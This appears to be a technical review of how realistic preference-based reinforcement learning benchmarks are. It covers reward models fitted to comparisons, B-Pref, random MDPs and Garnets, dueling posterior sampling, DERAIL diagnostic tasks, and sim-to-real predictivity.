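# Realism of benchmark environments for testing preference-based reinforcement learning

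## Preference-based reinforcement learning and the parts of a benchmark

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a robot controller or a chatbot, from judgements of which of two behaviours is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that gives the agent's behaviour a numerical score. Such formulas are hard to write for tasks like cleaning a table, but a person can usually watch two attempts and pick the better one. When people supply the judgements, PbRL is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), especially for language models.

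Researchers mostly test preference-based reinforcement learning methods in artificial settings, where a reward function exists and a program computes the judgements from it. Whether the results hold in practical use depends on the tests' components.

### The decision problem

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *S-EPOA* (2024), one of many PbRL papers to use it, defines an MDP as a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, and $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $r(s,a)$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$) gives later rewards less weight. For a simulated walking robot, the state might hold joint angles and speeds, the actions are motor torques, a physics engine determines the next state, and the reward might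 be forward speed.

A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action. A run of the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Some work, such as *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), fixes the episode length and does not discount rewards. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory with a fixed number of steps.

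In PbRL the agent never receives $r$, so the review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a variant of the MDP in which a preference relation between trajectories replaces the numeric reward.

### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the training loop on which much later work builds.

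1. The agent acts under its current policy and stores the trajectories.
2. The algorithm selects pairs of segments from them.
3. A teacher compares the two segments of each pair and marks one as better or both as equal. If the teacher cannot compare them, the algorithm drops the pair.
4. The algorithm fits a reward model, a neural network $\hat r$ that predicts a reward for each step, to all the labels so far.
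5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible, and the cycle repeats.

In their experiments, the segments were video clips of one to two seconds, and paid contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. For step 2, the team trained several reward models at once and asked about the pairs the models disagreed on most, though on some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

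The repetition matters because when the team collected all labels at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised this part behaved oddly. In the video game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Step 4 needs an assumption about how teachers choose. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, the probability that a teacher prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^2$ depends on the difference between their summed rewards:

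$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

Equal sums give a probability of one half, and a large gap gives a probability close to 0 or 1. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, with a difference in points standing for a chance of winning. The reward model is then the function that minimises the cross-entropy loss over the set $\mathcal D$ of labelled pairs:

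$$\mathcal L(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)\in\mathcal D} \Big[\mu(1)\log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu(2)\log \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\Big].$$

Here $\mu$ records the label: $(1,0)$ if the teacher chose the first segment, $(0,1)$ for the other one, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie.

Suppose the current reward model predicts rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 for the three steps of segment $\sigma^1$, a sum of 2.0, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for those of $\sigma^2$, a sum of 1.0. The formula gives $e^2/(e^2+e^1) \approx 0.73$ as the probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$. The pair adds $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss if the teacher does prefer $\sigma^1$, 1.31 if the teacher prefers $\sigma^2$, and 0.81 if the teacher declares a tie. An unexpected label also has a larger effect on the model, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the two sums has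 magnitude 0.73 after the unexpected answer and 0.27 after the expected one. The label applies to the whole segment, so it takes further comparisons to work out which of the three steps accounted for the preference.

People also make mistakes, even when one clip is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the teacher answers at random, which lowers the 0.73 above to 0.71.

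When two segments have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, so the labels determine only differences in reward, not its level. This makes a trained agent's predicted return a poor test score. A worse problem is that the agent has been trained to find behaviour that the reward model rates highly, including behaviour it rates highly by mistake, so a test needs a measure other than predicted return.

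Some methods use no reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), common in language-model training, trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. It replaces the summed reward in the formula with a scaled measure of how much more probable a reply is under the policy than under the starting model.

### The five parts of a benchmark

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark made specifically for PbRL. It illustrates the five parts that any such test has, whether or not its designers chose them deliberately.

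| Part | What it settles | Choice in B-Pref |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The states, the actions and how actions change the state | Two simulated walking tasks and two simulated robot-arm tasks |
| Ground-truth reward | Which behaviour counts as good; hidden from the learner | The tasks' existing reward functions, with a number at every step |
| Teacher | Who or what turns a pair of segments into a label | A program that reads the ground-truth reward, in one faultless and five altered versions |
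| Data or query budget | The behaviour available for comparison and the number of labels allowed | The agent's own experience, under a cap on queries that the experimenters vary |
| Score | The number that ranks the methods | Return relative to an agent trained on the ground-truth reward; success rate on the arm tasks |

In B-Pref, the teacher computes labels from the ground-truth reward, and the experimenters use the same reward to score the finished agent. The labels and the score therefore reflect the same goal, which nobody can guarantee with a human teacher. Christiano and colleagues encountered this problem in their robotics tasks, whose original rewards included a penalty for large torques. They removed the penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque.

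Dynamics can also carry information about the goal. In the original versions of some of these tasks, an episode ended when the robot fell over, so an agent could learn without any labels that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues replaced this rule with a penalty in the hidden reward.

In offline PbRL, the learner works from a fixed set of recorded trajectories rather than collecting data through its own exploration. Whoever assembles the recordings therefore decides which behaviours the teacher can compare.

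A relative return of 1 means that the agent lost nothing by learning from comparisons, and values above 1 are possible. With 1,400 computed labels, the robotics agents of Christiano and colleagues did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier for behaviour that later paid off. Work on small synthetic problems, such as MDPs with randomly drawn transitions and rewards, often reports regret instead. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is an example. Regret is the total return lost during learning compared with the best policy, so it also includes the mistakes an agent makes while it learns.

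### Why the reward is usually known

A benchmark with a ground-truth reward tests PbRL on tasks that do not need PbRL. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this, writing of tasks without a reward function that "this is the situation where our approach would be practically useful". They trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. They had no formula for a good backflip, so they could only judge the result by eye and publish the video.

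Using human labels instead of the known reward is also slow. Lee and colleagues compared two algorithms on four tasks with ten runs each, for a total of 80 training runs for a single type of teacher. At 700 queries per run and three to five seconds per query, human labels for that comparison would take roughly 47 to 78 hours, not counting reruns with different settings. A program answers immediately and for free. Lee and colleagues gave speed as one reason for simulating the teacher. Another was that nobody has access to a person's "true" reward function for scoring.

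*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) shows the effect on practice in a survey of 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half of the studies had tested their algorithms with people other than the authors, and only 41% of those with human participants included non-experts. In Muslimani and Taylor's own experiment, 16 participants gave 40 or 48 comparisons per run on two simple balancing tasks, chosen because they can be solved with few labels. Even so, a session took 1 to 1.5 hours.

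Tests with people are still small in more recent papers. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), whose method learns from ratings of behaviour, reports a study with eight participants. In *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from teachers with conflicting goals, the authors acted as the two teachers and each gave 200 labels in under half an hour. The paper presents this as a demonstration of feasibility, and it can show little more than that.

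### Two senses of realism

A benchmark can be realistic because its physics, images, goals and teacher resemble those of practical use, or because its results predict results in practical use (predictive validity). *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies the theory of psychological testing to machine learning and treats validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. On this view, a benchmark may support one conclusion but not another, so each conclusion needs its own evidence.

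In a robot navigation experiment reported in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019), a simulated room was realistic in one sense but not the other, since it looked like the real room but predicted very little about success there. The researchers made 3D scans of a laboratory room in three obstacle layouts and loaded them into Habitat, a navigation simulator. Nine trained navigation models then ran between the same start and goal points in the real room and in the simulated one. With simulator settings close to those of a 2019 public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. The simulated robot slid along a wall when it hit one, and the models had learned to use this to cut corners, but the real robot stopped on contact. Nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in the simulator, while their real success rates varied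 widely.

Kadian and colleagues then searched for the simulator settings with the highest correlation. The best settings, with sliding switched off and no noise in the robot's movements, reached 0.844. Real motors are noisy, so in this respect the most predictive simulator was less faithful. But switching off sliding made the physics more faithful, and Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of motor noise did not match the real noise. They also picked the settings and reported the correlation on the same nine models, which tends to inflate the result. Visual resemblance mattered too, since deleting 5% of the triangles in the scanned surfaces cut the correlation by 23%. Still, nobody could have told from the simulator's appearance which settings would predict best, and finding out took 40.5 hours of trials on the real robot.

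### Predicting scores and predicting order

Predictive validity can mean that a benchmark predicts the score a method will reach in practice, or only that it predicts which of two methods will do better.

*YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) measured how well simulation predicts both success rates and policy rankings for two-armed robots handling cups, tape and pens. It compared two control policies on each of three tasks in three scenes, with 20 real and 80 simulated trials per policy. Simulated success rates were off by 31.4 percentage points on average, too inaccurate to forecast real ones. But the policy that did better in simulation also did better in reality in eight of the nine comparisons. Guessing would do that well about 2% of the time if the comparisons were independent, but they are not fully independent because the same pair of policies recurs in each scene.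 In the one exception, the real success rates were 40% and 35%, a difference of one trial in 20, so the real experiment gives little evidence of which policy was better.

Image recognition shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Freiesleben and Zezulka review the evidence on ImageNet, the benchmark that dominated the field in the 2010s. When other researchers rebuilt its test set using the original procedure, models scored about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better much more strongly than it supports claims about their error rates.

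Kadian and colleagues used the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which measures how closely the scores fit a straight line. Li, Hsu and colleagues, in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), point out that this correlation can swing widely when all policies perform about equally well, because small differences in the real trials are often noise. They propose a measure that adds a penalty for each pair of policies that the simulation ranks in the wrong order, equal to the difference in their real performance. Swapping policies with real success rates of 40% and 35% adds a penalty of 5 points, while swapping policies at 80% and 30% adds 50.

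A researcher choosing between PbRL methods only needs a benchmark to rank them correctly, but an engineer deciding whether 700 labels will produce a usable robot also needs accurate scores. Neither robot study tests this directly for PbRL, because both compared finished policies. A PbRL benchmark compares training methods, and each method's result depends on the teacher and the query budget as much as on the physics.

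## Random Markov decision processes and other small synthetic environments

The simplest PbRL benchmarks consist of numbered states and a table that gives the probability of moving from each state to every other one under each action. In a random MDP, a program draws this table and the rewards from probability distributions. Such problems have no physics and look nothing like a robot or a conversation, but a computer can solve them exactly, and researchers use them mostly to test algorithms with mathematical guarantees.

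### Generating a random MDP

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Novoseller and colleagues, gives a complete recipe:

1. Fix 10 states and 5 actions, which makes 50 state-action pairs.
2. For each pair, draw ten probabilities, one for each possible next state, from a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters set to 0.1. (A Dirichlet distribution produces lists of probabilities that sum to 1.)
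3. Draw the rewards from an exponential distribution with rate 5, which yields many small values and a few large ones.
4. Subtract the smallest reward from all of them and divide by the mean, so that the minimum is 0 and the mean is 1.
5. Let each episode run for 50 steps.

The rescaling in step 4 cancels the rate chosen in step 3, so any other rate would give the same problems. The Dirichlet parameter matters a great deal. With $K$ possible next states and parameter $a$, each probability has a mean square of $(a+1)/(K(Ka+1))$, and adding up all $K$ of them gives

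$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2\Big] = \frac{a+1}{Ka+1}.$$

This is the chance that the same action, taken twice in the same state, leads to the same next state both times. If $n$ next states were equally likely, the chance would be $1/n$, so its reciprocal serves as an effective number of next states. For $K = 10$:

| Dirichlet parameter $a$ | Chance of the same next state twice | Effective number of next states |
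|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 9.2 |

At the top of the table, an action almost always takes the agent to one particular state, and the agent has to find a good route. At the bottom, every action leads to every state with similar probability. The agent has little control over where it goes next, so its best policy is close to choosing the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. Changing one number therefore turns a planning problem into something close to ten separate choices among five actions.

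Novoseller and colleagues write that they chose their parameters to make both the transitions and the rewards sparse. A value of 0.1 does make the transitions sparse, but the rewards are less sparse than the word suggests. After the rescaling, only one of the 50 pairs has a reward of zero, about half have rewards above 0.7, and the largest reward averages about 4.6. Short-sighted behaviour is a decent start in these problems. An agent that acts at random earns about 1 per step, while one that always takes the best immediate reward earns about 2.3, roughly the expected maximum of five exponential draws with mean 1.

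### Garnet problems

Garnet problems, which researchers have used since the 1990s, set the number of next states directly. *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2022) describes the usual recipe, which takes three whole numbers: the number of states, the number of actions and the branching factor $b$. For each state-action pair, the generator picks $b$ different next states at random. It then cuts the interval from 0 to 1 at $b-1$ random points and uses the lengths of the pieces as probabilities. The paper's example has only 8 states, 2 actions and $b = 2$.

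Cutting an interval this way is the same as drawing from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1 over the $b$ chosen states, so the effective number of next states is $(b+1)/2$. The random MDPs of Novoseller and colleagues have an effective number of 1.8, which is between the values for Garnets with $b = 2$ and $b = 3$. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (2014) used problems with 50 to 200 states and branching factors of 1 (which makes every transition deterministic), 2 and 10.

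Two papers that report results on Garnets may have tested quite different kinds of problem, because the rewards and transitions vary from paper to paper. The 2022 recipe draws a reward between −1 and 1 for every state. In *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (2016), 90% of the states have zero reward and the rest have rewards between 1 and 2. *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (2019) also rewards only a tenth of the states, but makes all $b$ next states equally likely. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) uses 50 states with 10 possible next states each, and a temperature setting that varies the problems from fully predictable to evenly random.

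The 2016 paper describes Garnets as "totally abstract while remaining representative of the problems that might be encountered in practice", and *Functional Acceleration for Policy Mirror Descent* (2024) repeats the claim in similar words. But nothing in the procedure for generating Garnets comes from a practical problem, so the claim would need separate evidence. These papers study reinforcement learning with numeric rewards, so a researcher has to add a teacher to turn a Garnet into a PbRL benchmark.

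### How dueling posterior sampling works

Novoseller and colleagues tested dueling posterior sampling (DPS), an algorithm that gets one label for each pair of whole episodes. DPS runs no extra episodes between labels, whereas many PbRL methods run thousands of simulated steps for each preference query. Novoseller and colleagues had in mind uses such as adaptive experiments and human-robot interaction, where trials are as hard to obtain as judgements.

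DPS keeps two probability distributions, one over the transition table and one over the rewards. Each combines a starting assumption (the prior) with the data so far, and the result is a posterior. A round has four steps:

1. Draw a transition table and a set of rewards from the posteriors, and compute the best policy for the MDP they define.
2. Make a fresh draw and compute a second policy in the same way.
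3. Run each policy for one episode in the real environment and ask the teacher which episode was better.
4. Update both posteriors.

While uncertainty is high, the two draws differ, so the policies also differ and the algorithm explores. As evidence accumulates, the draws become more similar and both policies approach the best one.

Updating the transition table only requires counting. The rewards are harder, because a single label has to be spread over the 100 steps of two episodes, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. DPS describes each episode by 50 counts, which record how often each state-action pair occurred. Let $x_i$ be the counts of the second episode in round $i$ minus those of the first, and let $y_i$ be $+\tfrac12$ if the teacher preferred the second episode and $-\tfrac12$ otherwise. The simplest version of DPS estimates the rewards by Bayesian linear regression:

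$$\hat r = M^{-1} \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the estimates small while there is little data. State-action pairs that occur more often in preferred episodes tend to get higher estimates. If a pair occurs equally often in both episodes of a comparison, its entry in $x_i$ is zero and the label gives no direct evidence about its reward. DPS then draws its rewards from a normal distribution centred on $\hat r$, with a covariance proportional to $M^{-1}$, so the least-tested rewards vary most from one draw to the next. Novoseller and colleagues also tried two versions based on Gaussian processes, a more flexible statistical model.

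For the linear version, they proved that regret grows asymptotically at a rate of $S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the number of steps. Regret counts the losses of both policies in each round. Because the rate is proportional to the square root of $T$, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. To their knowledge, this was the first such guarantee for PbRL.

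### The DPS experiments

Novoseller and colleagues simulated a teacher that sometimes makes mistakes. They used the Bradley-Terry model with an added temperature $c$, so that the teacher prefers the better episode with probability $1/(1+e^{-g/c})$, where $g$ is the gap in return. They also used a linear model, in which this probability rises with the gap from one half to 1 at the largest possible gap.

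Suppose one episode in a random MDP beats another by 5 points, a tenth of what an agent acting at random earns in 50 steps. The teacher then labels the pair correctly with these probabilities:

| Label noise | Chance of a correct label |
|---|---|
| Logistic, $c = 0.001$ | almost 1 |
| Logistic, $c = 1$ | 0.993 |
| Logistic, $c = 2$ | 0.92 |
| Logistic, $c = 10$ | 0.62 |
| Linear | about 0.51 |

The proof covers only the linear model, in which a label on such a pair is nearly random. The paper's main plots show results for the two least noisy logistic teachers, so the experiments mostly test whether DPS works outside the conditions of its theorem.

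For comparison, the team ran an earlier PbRL algorithm, Every-Visit Preference Monte Carlo (EPMC), and posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL). PSRL receives the true reward at every step, so its performance is roughly the best that a preference learner could achieve. Each algorithm ran 100 times per setting. DPS clearly outperformed EPMC and came close to PSRL on the random MDPs and in two other environments.

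EPMC explores by taking random actions with some probability, which lowers its reward throughout learning, so a score based on reward earned during learning puts it at a disadvantage. Novoseller and colleagues tuned EPMC separately for each noise level but tuned DPS only on the least noisy labels, so poor tuning does not explain EPMC's loss. DPS's prior on transitions was also not matched to the generator. It used a Dirichlet parameter of 1, which implies 5.5 effective next states, while the actual problems had 1.8.

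Another environment was a simplified Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Episodes last 500 steps unless the car reaches the top sooner. The theorem assumes episodes of fixed length, so it does not cover the good result in this environment either.

### RiverSwim and the benefit of noisier labels

The remaining environment, RiverSwim, has only six states and two actions. The states form a row, and the agent starts at the left end. Swimming left, with the current, always works and earns a small reward at the left end. Swimming right often fails, but the reward at the right end is much larger, and the best policy is always to swim right. An agent finds the small reward almost at once and has to give it up for many steps before it learns about the larger one.

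On RiverSwim, most versions of DPS performed best with the second-least noisy teacher ($c = 1$), not the nearly perfect one. Novoseller and colleagues explain that nearly perfect labels make DPS more likely to get stuck collecting the small reward. Early episodes seldom reach the right-hand end, so the better of two is usually the one that collected the small reward for longer. An accurate teacher reliably prefers that episode, while a less accurate one sometimes prefers the episode that went further right, which keeps the right-hand actions under consideration.

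The team had tuned DPS on the nearly perfect labels, which should have favoured that setting, so tuning is an unlikely explanation. This is one result from one six-state problem, but it shows that more accurate labels do not always produce a better agent, because the labels also influence what the agent tries next.

### Two environments, different margins

Novoseller and colleagues took both RiverSwim and the idea of testing on random MDPs from *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013). That paper analyses PSRL and uses numeric rewards, not preferences. Before each episode, PSRL draws one MDP from its posterior and follows the best policy for that MDP. Osband and colleagues compared it with UCRL2, an "optimistic" algorithm that treats every poorly known action as if it were as good as the data plausibly allow. They ran both algorithms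 for 10,000 steps in 20 simulations per environment, either in 20-step episodes or without resets.

| Environment | Regret of PSRL | Regret of UCRL2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs, 20-step episodes | 10,400 | 59,200 | 5.7 |
| Random MDPs, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 | 15.5 |
| RiverSwim, 20-step episodes | 69 | 1,260 | 18.3 |
| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 | 34.3 |

PSRL outperformed UCRL2 in all four settings, but by very different margins. With episodes, UCRL2 lost about 6 times as much reward as PSRL on the random MDPs and 18 times as much on RiverSwim. Removing the resets changed the ratio about as much as changing the environment did. The size of PSRL's advantage in one setting therefore does not predict its size in another.

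The random MDPs also favoured PSRL, because Osband and colleagues drew them from the same distribution that PSRL used as its prior. Their main theorem holds under this condition, but nobody has such a prior for a practical task. PSRL's success did not depend on a matching prior, however, since it won by a larger margin on RiverSwim, where the prior was wrong.

The random MDPs broke another of the theorem's conditions, that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the table reports regret per simulation, UCRL2 without resets lost an average of 11 points per step, which is impossible with rewards in that range. A simulation checks a theorem only when the generated environments satisfy the theorem's assumptions, which is easy to verify when the environments are small.

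### What small environments do well

A random MDP with 10 states, 5 actions and 50 steps has up to $5^{500}$ policies that assign one definite action to each state and step. Dynamic programming still finds the best one with about 25,000 multiplications by working backwards from the last step, so researchers can compute regret exactly. B-Pref instead measures performance against another trained agent, which may not be optimal.

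Researchers can also use the exact optimum to test theory. If regret is proven to grow with the square root of time, they can plot it to see whether it does so at practical scales or only after millions of steps. If an algorithm fails, they can compare its estimate of every transition and reward with the true value.

Small problems also take little compute. To tune EPMC, a baseline, Novoseller and colleagues tried 81 combinations of two settings, with 100 runs each at five noise levels, for a total of 40,500 runs per environment. They used an ordinary desktop computer with some help from a cloud server. With so many runs, a researcher can draw hundreds of different problems and average over them, so the result does not depend on the quirks of a single task.

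Averaging results over random Markov decision processes hides rare difficulties. A trap like the one in RiverSwim needs several low-reward states in a row with a high-reward state at the end, and independent random draws seldom produce that. Someone who wants to know how an algorithm copes with a particular difficulty has to build it into the environment.

### Diagnostic tasks

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, built a suite of tasks for testing algorithms that learn from human data. They compare the tasks to software unit tests, which check one function at a time. Each task should be as simple as possible and isolate a single ability or fault, and the suite should cover many abilities and faults. Freire and colleagues tested an open-source implementation of the method of Christiano and colleagues, along with several algorithms that learn from demonstrations. Each ran with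 15 random seeds for 500,000 steps per task. A program computed the preferences from the true reward.

EarlyTerm has three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until the episode ends after 10 steps, or enter the third, which ends the episode at once. Each step gives a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should stop as soon as it can.

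The preference learner's results ranged from optimal to no better than random. Its implementation compared segments of equal length. When every step gives the same reward, two segments of equal length always have the same return, so the labels contain no information. The reward model kept its random initial values, and the agent succeeded or failed by luck.

Tuning could not fix this, because the labels are identical in the two versions of the task while the correct behaviours are opposite. Adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change which of two equal-length segments is preferred, so these comparisons cannot determine the constant. It does not affect the best behaviour when all episodes have the same length, but when the agent can end an episode, it can determine whether the agent should do so. Comparing whole episodes would help, since the longer one would be preferred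 in EarlyTerm+ and the shorter one in EarlyTerm−.

Freire and colleagues found that two implementations of one demonstration-based algorithm matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while a third did the reverse. A larger benchmark can hide such a fault. For example, on a walking task where a fall ends the episode, a built-in tendency to prolong episodes would be mistaken for skill.

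The Branching environment tests exploration by making the agent choose between two options ten times in a row, with only one sequence reaching the goal. Any wrong choice leads to a dead end and earns nothing. An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 1,024 episodes, or about 49 times in the full 500,000 steps. If neither episode in a comparison reaches the goal, the result is a tie, which gives the reward model no information.

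Here the preference learner did worse than the algorithms that could copy a demonstration. Freire and colleagues attribute this to the training loop, which takes its comparisons from the agent's own behaviour. When the agent happens to reach a new and valuable state, the reward model has no data on it and gives it an arbitrary value, probably lower than the value of a familiar, fairly good state. Training then steers the agent away from the new state, so the teacher never compares it.

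They tried three changes:

- Slower training of the policy, so that it stays varied for longer, helped a little on Branching.
- A 10% chance of a random action while collecting episodes for comparison gave the most stable results, as good as or better than the original on every task.
- A bonus for behaviour that had rarely appeared in comparisons helped on Branching but did badly on two tasks with many states, where the agent apparently explored too much.

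Only a suite with several separate tasks could show both effects of the bonus. On a single complex task they might have cancelled out.

The same weakness appeared in a third task, NoisyObs, in which an agent has to find the centre of a grid while its observations include irrelevant random numbers. The average return was higher with 50 random numbers than with 5 or 500, and with 5, results varied widely between runs. Freire and colleagues suspect that some randomness kept the agent exploring instead of settling on one behaviour too soon. Novoseller and colleagues offer a similar explanation for RiverSwim, where the noise was in the labels instead of the observations.

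Freire and colleagues present their suite as a complement to realistic benchmarks. They also argue that an algorithm that passes enough diagnostic tasks should do well in general, but all their evidence for the three changes comes from the suite itself. A failure is more informative than a pass because a three-state problem has few other possible explanations for it. But they used mostly default settings, so tuning might fix some of the failures, though not the one on EarlyTerm.

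### Recent practice

Theoretical work on PbRL still uses the feedback protocol of DPS. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) prove that average regret shrinks towards zero for a learner that runs two policies from the same starting state and receives one label per episode. Their "kernel" assumptions about the rewards and transitions let a learner apply what it learns about one state to similar ones. Random MDPs and Garnets have no such similarity because the generator draws each state's transitions independently, so a method designed to exploit similarity would have nothing to exploit there.

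Some recent papers have also changed how they measure performance. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) aims for the best policy at the end of learning rather than minimising regret, the losses accumulated along the way. Regret suits a setting where each trial affects a patient or a user, while the quality of the final policy is more relevant when training takes place in a simulator. The two goals can conflict, since an algorithm that only explores may lose a great deal during learning and still finish with a good policy.

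In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) prove guarantees of both kinds for a broad class of MDPs. Their main experiment was a simulated control task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. They computed preferences from the task's built-in reward and ran each algorithm 10 times. All three versions of their method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The version that selected the most informative comparisons reached the highest reward with far fewer queries.

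This experiment is less abstract than a random MDP, but also less precise. Nobody computed the optimal policy, so the reference is an agent trained with a standard algorithm, as in B-Pref. The proofs also assume a subroutine that reliably finds a nearly optimal policy for any given reward, while the experiment used 30 steps of ordinary training, which doesn't guarantee this. In theory, the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of rounds in the worst case, so the savings on the pole task show that some problems are easier than the worst case, but not how common they are. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple control tasks with synthetic feedback and call for tests with people or language models as teachers.

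*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) uses small environments to support a broader claim of "strong in-context generalization to unseen tasks". The researchers train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on many related tasks. It then adapts to a new task from at most three recorded trajectories with preference labels, without further training. The main environments are DarkRoom, a grid in which the agent has 100 steps to find a hidden goal, and a simulated robot hand that has to reach a point in space. However, the unseen tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks and differ in the goal's location.

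With a label for every step, the method matched a baseline trained on full rewards in DarkRoom, but only with high-quality recorded trajectories. One version beat that baseline on the reaching task. Results were weaker with one label per pair of trajectories, which is closer to what a person could provide. The simulated teacher labels a single step by favouring the action with the better long-term outcome under the optimal policy. That outcome is easy to compute in a small grid, but a person teaching a new task often does not know the best way to finish it.

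## How random, control and dialogue environments differ in structure

Random MDPs, simulated robots and conversations all fit the definition of an MDP, but they differ in ways that affect learning from preferences. The table gives typical values. A token is a word or part of a word. A language model's state is all the text so far.

| Property | Random MDP | Simulated robot | Language-model dialogue |
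|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | Often 10 to 200 | Unlimited: lists of joint angles and speeds | Every possible text |
| Similarity between nearby states | None | Strong, except at moments of contact | Partial: paraphrases need similar answers, but one "not" can reverse a meaning |
| Transitions | Usually random | Mostly deterministic after the start | Deterministic within a reply, random when a user answers |
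| Horizon | About 50 steps | Often 1,000 steps | Hundreds of tokens, or a few turns |
| Reward | At almost every step, or in a tenth of the states | Usually at every step | Usually one judgement at the end |
| Can a person judge a segment? | No, it is a list of numbers | Usually, from a video | Usually, by reading, though checking facts takes time |

### States and similarity

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about $10^{470}$ different replies of 100 tokens, so it can try only a tiny fraction of them. Learning is still possible because similar states usually need similar behaviour. If a walking robot should push off at a knee angle of 40 degrees, it should probably do so at 41 degrees too, and a neural network can learn such patterns.

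The rewards in a random MDP follow no pattern, so a reward model has to learn each one separately. Random MDPs therefore can't show whether a reward model generalises well, or whether it gives high rewards to behaviour that only looks good.

*Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (Conserva and Rauber, 2022) offers a partial remedy. Its software package, Colosseum, can replace the state numbers of a small MDP with observations such as grid coordinates, with or without noise. Researchers can then test neural networks on a problem whose optimal policy they can still compute. This helps when the underlying MDP is a grid, where nearby squares really are alike, but no choice of observations would make the states of a random MDP alike.

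### Diameter and suboptimality gap

Conserva and Rauber distinguish two sources of difficulty: reaching all the states, and working out a good policy from the data collected there. The diameter measures the first. It is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect, for an agent that takes the best route:

$$D = \max_{s \ne s'} \min_{\pi} T^{\pi}_{s \to s'},$$

where $T^{\pi}_{s \to s'}$ is the expected time to get from $s$ to $s'$ under policy $\pi$. Suppose six states form a row, and each move succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Crossing the row takes $5/p$ steps on average, which is 5 steps if moves always work and 50 if they work one time in ten. Randomness alone can therefore produce a large diameter.

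The suboptimality gap measures how much an action costs compared with the best one:

$$\Delta(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a).$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $V^*(s)$ is the highest $Q^*(s,a)$ over all actions. A small gap makes the best action hard to identify, but choosing a wrong action with a small gap loses little return. Small gaps therefore matter more when the goal is the exact optimum than when a good policy is enough. A third measure, the environmental value norm, is the largest standard deviation of the next state's value over all states and actions. It is zero when transitions are deterministic.

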